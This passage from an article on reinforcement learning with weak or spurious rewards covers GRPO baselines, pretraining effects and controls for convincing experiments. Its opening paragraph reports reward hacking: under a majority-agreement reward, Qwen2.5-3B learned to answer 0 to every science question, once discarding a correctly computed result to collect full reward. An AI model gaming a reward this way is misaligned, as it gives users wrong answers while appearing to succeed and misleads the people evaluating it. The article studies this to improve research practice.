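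Rewards based on the model's own outputs mostly failed. When the reward was agreement with the majority answer, Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer 0 to every science question. In one response, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

To test the role of pretraining, Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, then used supervised fine-tuning to train it on written-out reasoning. The model improved under all three kinds of weak supervision. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not lead to improvement with few examples or majority rewards.

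They also varied the baseline while keeping rewards correct, replacing GRPO's group mean with a constant of 0 or 1 in a set of science experiments. With a baseline of 0, correct responses have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones have an advantage of 0, so the policy learns only from successes. With a baseline of 1, it learns only from failures. Both versions reached about the same single-attempt accuracy as standard GRPO with both 8 and 1,024 training examples, and generalised similarly to new problems.

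The theory of baselines predicts this result, since a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The experiment avoided two known biases by taking one gradient step per batch and removing the division by response length. The constants do add noise. At a success rate of 50%, the average squared advantage is 0.5 with a baseline of 0 or 1, and 0.25 with a baseline equal to the success rate. At 5%, it is 0.05 with a baseline of 0, 0.95 with a baseline of 1, and 0.0475 with the success rate. Extreme success rates were less common in the experiment because Rahman and colleagues had removed problems that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts.

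Earlier work had found that learning only from failures was better for pass@k in mathematics. The logit formula offers a possible reason. When all advantages are zero or negative, their sum is negative, so every response the policy did not sample gains some probability. Averaged over many groups, the updates in which the policy does sample those responses cancel this gain, but it may help preserve variety in a short run. Rahman and colleagues' baseline comparison does not contradict the pass@k finding, because it mainly concerned single attempts.

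### Controls for a convincing experiment

The most informative control, which the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends, is a second training run with random rewards and everything else unchanged. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards gained only 7.7 points more than random ones. For Mao and colleagues' checkpoint from the end of pretraining, the difference was 75 points. Both kinds of run need several seeds, because random rewards can produce a large gain in one run and almost none in another. Researchers should also choose the final checkpoint using questions outside the test set, and report the average over runs as well as the best.

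Researchers should put as much effort into evaluating the untrained model as the trained one, by trying several prompts, including one with worked examples, and allowing enough length for a complete answer. At least some test problems should be written or generated after the model's training data was collected. Repeating the experiment on a second model family helps check whether the result depends on behavior specific to one family, such as Qwen's use of code.

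To support a claim that training created a new ability, researchers also need to report pass@k for both the base and trained models, using the same sampling settings and stating the largest k tested. On problems with short answers, they need to check the reasoning in the successful responses, since a base model with hundreds of attempts will get some answers right by luck.
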